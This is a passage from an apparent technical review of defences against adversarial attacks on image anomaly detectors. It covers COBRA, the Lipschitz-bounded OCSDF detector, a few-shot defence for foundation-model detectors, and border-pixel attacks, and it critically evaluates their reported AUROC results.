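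*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) proposes COBRA, which is better suited to such flaws. COBRA applies at least two random distortions to a normal image, such as rotating it, erasing a patch or pasting one part over another. It then checks the result with a separate model of normal images. If the distorted image still looks more normal than the least typical 5% of normal images, COBRA distorts it again.

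COBRA also modifies contrastive learning, a common technique that trains a network to bring two lightly edited versions of the same image together and push different images apart. The standard technique pushes normal images away from each other, even though the detector should keep them close. COBRA puts extra weight on separating each normal image from its own distorted version, and treats the attacked version of an image as a copy that should stay close to the original. A test image scores high if it is unlike every normal training image.

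On MVTec-AD, COBRA's AUROC was 0.891 without an attack and 0.751 under PGD with a limit of 2/255, compared with 0.149 for RODEO under attack. An adaptive version of AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, lowered COBRA's AUROC to 0.748. Most of the gain came from the type of manufactured anomaly. The AUROC under attack was 0.108 without manufactured anomalies, 0.129 with rotated images and 0.708 with simple cutting and pasting.

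The advantage does not hold for every dataset. On CIFAR-10, COBRA scored 0.623 under changes of up to 4/255, while RODEO scored 0.702 under changes twice as large. A defender therefore has to guess what real anomalies will look like, even though training requires no real ones. Fogla raised a similar concern about using simulated attacks to choose features.

Some of COBRA's figures also look wrong. Its AUROC rises under attack from 0.928 to 0.964 on MNIST and from 0.607 to 0.849 on photographs of carpet. An attack that pushes the scores in the intended directions cannot improve the ranking, so either the attack failed on these images or the results contain an error. In both cases, the other results under attack deserve some caution.

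Both papers attack the two kinds of image together in these tests. If the attack works properly, AUROC against evasion alone should be at least as high as the figures given here. Adversarial training worsens detection on unaltered images. Without an attack, COBRA's AUROC averaged over ten datasets was 0.841 with adversarial training and 0.907 without it.

### Limiting how fast the score can change

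The results so far depend on the attacks that researchers tried. A guarantee is possible if the detector's score cannot change faster than its input. Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build a detector, OCSDF, with this property. If s is the anomaly score, then for any two images x and x′

|s(x′) − s(x)| ≤ ‖x′ − x‖,

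where ‖x′ − x‖ is the straight-line distance between them, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The network's structure enforces this limit, whatever data it trains on.

Suppose a novel image scores 0.9, the threshold is 0.5, and the score can change by no more than the distance the image is moved. To evade detection, an attacker must move the image a distance of at least 0.4, whatever search method they use. In an ordinary network, the score can change much faster. Béthune and colleagues trained ordinary networks on simple two-dimensional data, and at the steepest points they found, the score changed by at least 27 to 1,421 times the distance moved. At a rate of 100, moving the image a distance of 0.004 could be enough to lower the score by 0.4.

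The score is meant to approximate the distance to the border of the normal region, so images far from normal data need larger changes. To learn the border, OCSDF also manufactures anomalies, but as points in pixel space rather than realistic images:

1. Choose random points across the whole range of possible images.
2. Move them towards the network's current estimate of the border.
3. Train the network to separate them from normal images, and repeat.

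Béthune and colleagues can calculate, without running an attack, the lowest AUROC that any attack up to a given size could cause. If an attacker can change both normal and novel images by up to ε, normal scores rise by at most ε and novel scores fall by at most ε, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2ε.

| Maximum length of the change | MNIST, guaranteed AUROC | CIFAR-10, guaranteed AUROC |
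|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.955 | 0.574 |
| 8/255 | 0.932 | 0.531 |
| 16/255 | 0.899 | 0.488 |
| 36/255 | 0.784 | 0.384 |
| 72/255 | 0.575 | 0.225 |

For evasion alone, the gap shrinks by only ε, so each guarantee holds for changes twice as long. On MNIST, the guaranteed AUROC against evasion with changes of length 72/255 is therefore 0.784, not 0.575. These figures are averages, and the guarantee varies widely between digits. With both kinds of image under attack at that size, it was 0.962 when the normal digit was 1 and 0.141 when it was 2.

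These sizes measure the total length of a change, so they can't be compared directly with the limits in the earlier tables, which apply to each pixel separately. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 25/255 gives a total length of 28 × 25/255, or 700/255, almost ten times the largest change in the guarantee table (72/255). OCSDF's AUROC on MNIST fell to 0.608 in the RODEO re-test, which allowed changes of 8/255 per pixel. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because such changes can be far longer than 72/255.

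OCSDF's main limitation is that it detects novel images poorly even without an attack, and a slowly changing score is useful only if it separates normal from novel images. Its AUROC in this setting was 0.574 on CIFAR-10, and barely exceeded 0.55 when Béthune and colleagues trained it on photographs of cats and tested it on dogs. They attribute this to straight-line distance being a poor measure of how different two photographs are. Moving a cat a few pixels can change the pixel values more than replacing it with a similar dog.

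### Starting from a large pretrained network

Many recent detectors describe images with a large pretrained network instead of training their own. They store descriptions of small patches from a few normal photographs and measure how far each patch of a new image is from its nearest stored match. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) hardens such a detector without retraining the large network, using as few as four normal images.

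The defence has two parts. The first shifts the image several times by a few pixels at random and takes the median of the resulting scores, because the large network divides images into a fixed grid of patches and the attacker's changes are tuned to that grid. The second is a small network that learns to turn the descriptions of altered normal images back into those of the originals.

On MVTec-AD, changes of up to 8/255 reversed the undefended detector's ranking of normal and damaged images. Khan and Krawczyk report that, across MVTec-AD and two other industrial datasets, the defence raises the AUROC under attack by about 27%, lowers it by no more than about 3% on unaltered images, and remains effective against an attack adapted to it. Because the undefended detector had failed badly, the gain alone does not show how reliable the hardened one is. The method needs far fewer normal images than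 COBRA, which trains on a full set.

The true robustness may be lower than measured. The distance to the nearest stored patch gives an attacker a poor gradient to follow, so Khan and Krawczyk trained a small network to approximate that distance and attacked the network instead. They trained it only on patches from normal images and describe it as accurate near unaltered patches. An evasion attack starts from damaged patches, which were not in the network's training data. An attack using a better approximation might find evasions that this one missed.

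### Attackers who can change more

A limit of 8/255 is convenient for researchers because an altered picture of a broken screw still shows a broken screw. They don't need a sandbox to check this, as they do to confirm that an altered PDF is still malicious. A detector that fails under such small changes will also fail against anyone who can make larger ones, because that attacker can still make the small changes. However, a detector that withstands small changes may still fail under larger ones.

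Lo and colleagues tested an attack that alters only a one-pixel-wide border but can change those pixels much more than an attack on the whole image. On MNIST, with a limit of 160/255 per pixel, the AUROC when both normal and anomalous images were attacked was 0.014 without a defence, 0.155 with adversarial training and 0.636 with PrincipaLS. On MVTec-AD, with a limit of 20/255, PrincipaLS reached only 0.164. Some protection therefore carried over from small changes across the whole image to larger ones at the edge, but much less for photographs of real objects than for digits.

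A real attacker may have little use for either kind of change. Altering individual pixels requires access to the image between the camera and the detector, and someone with that access could substitute an old photograph of an intact part. An attacker without that access could paint over a crack or turn the part so that the damage faces away from the camera.
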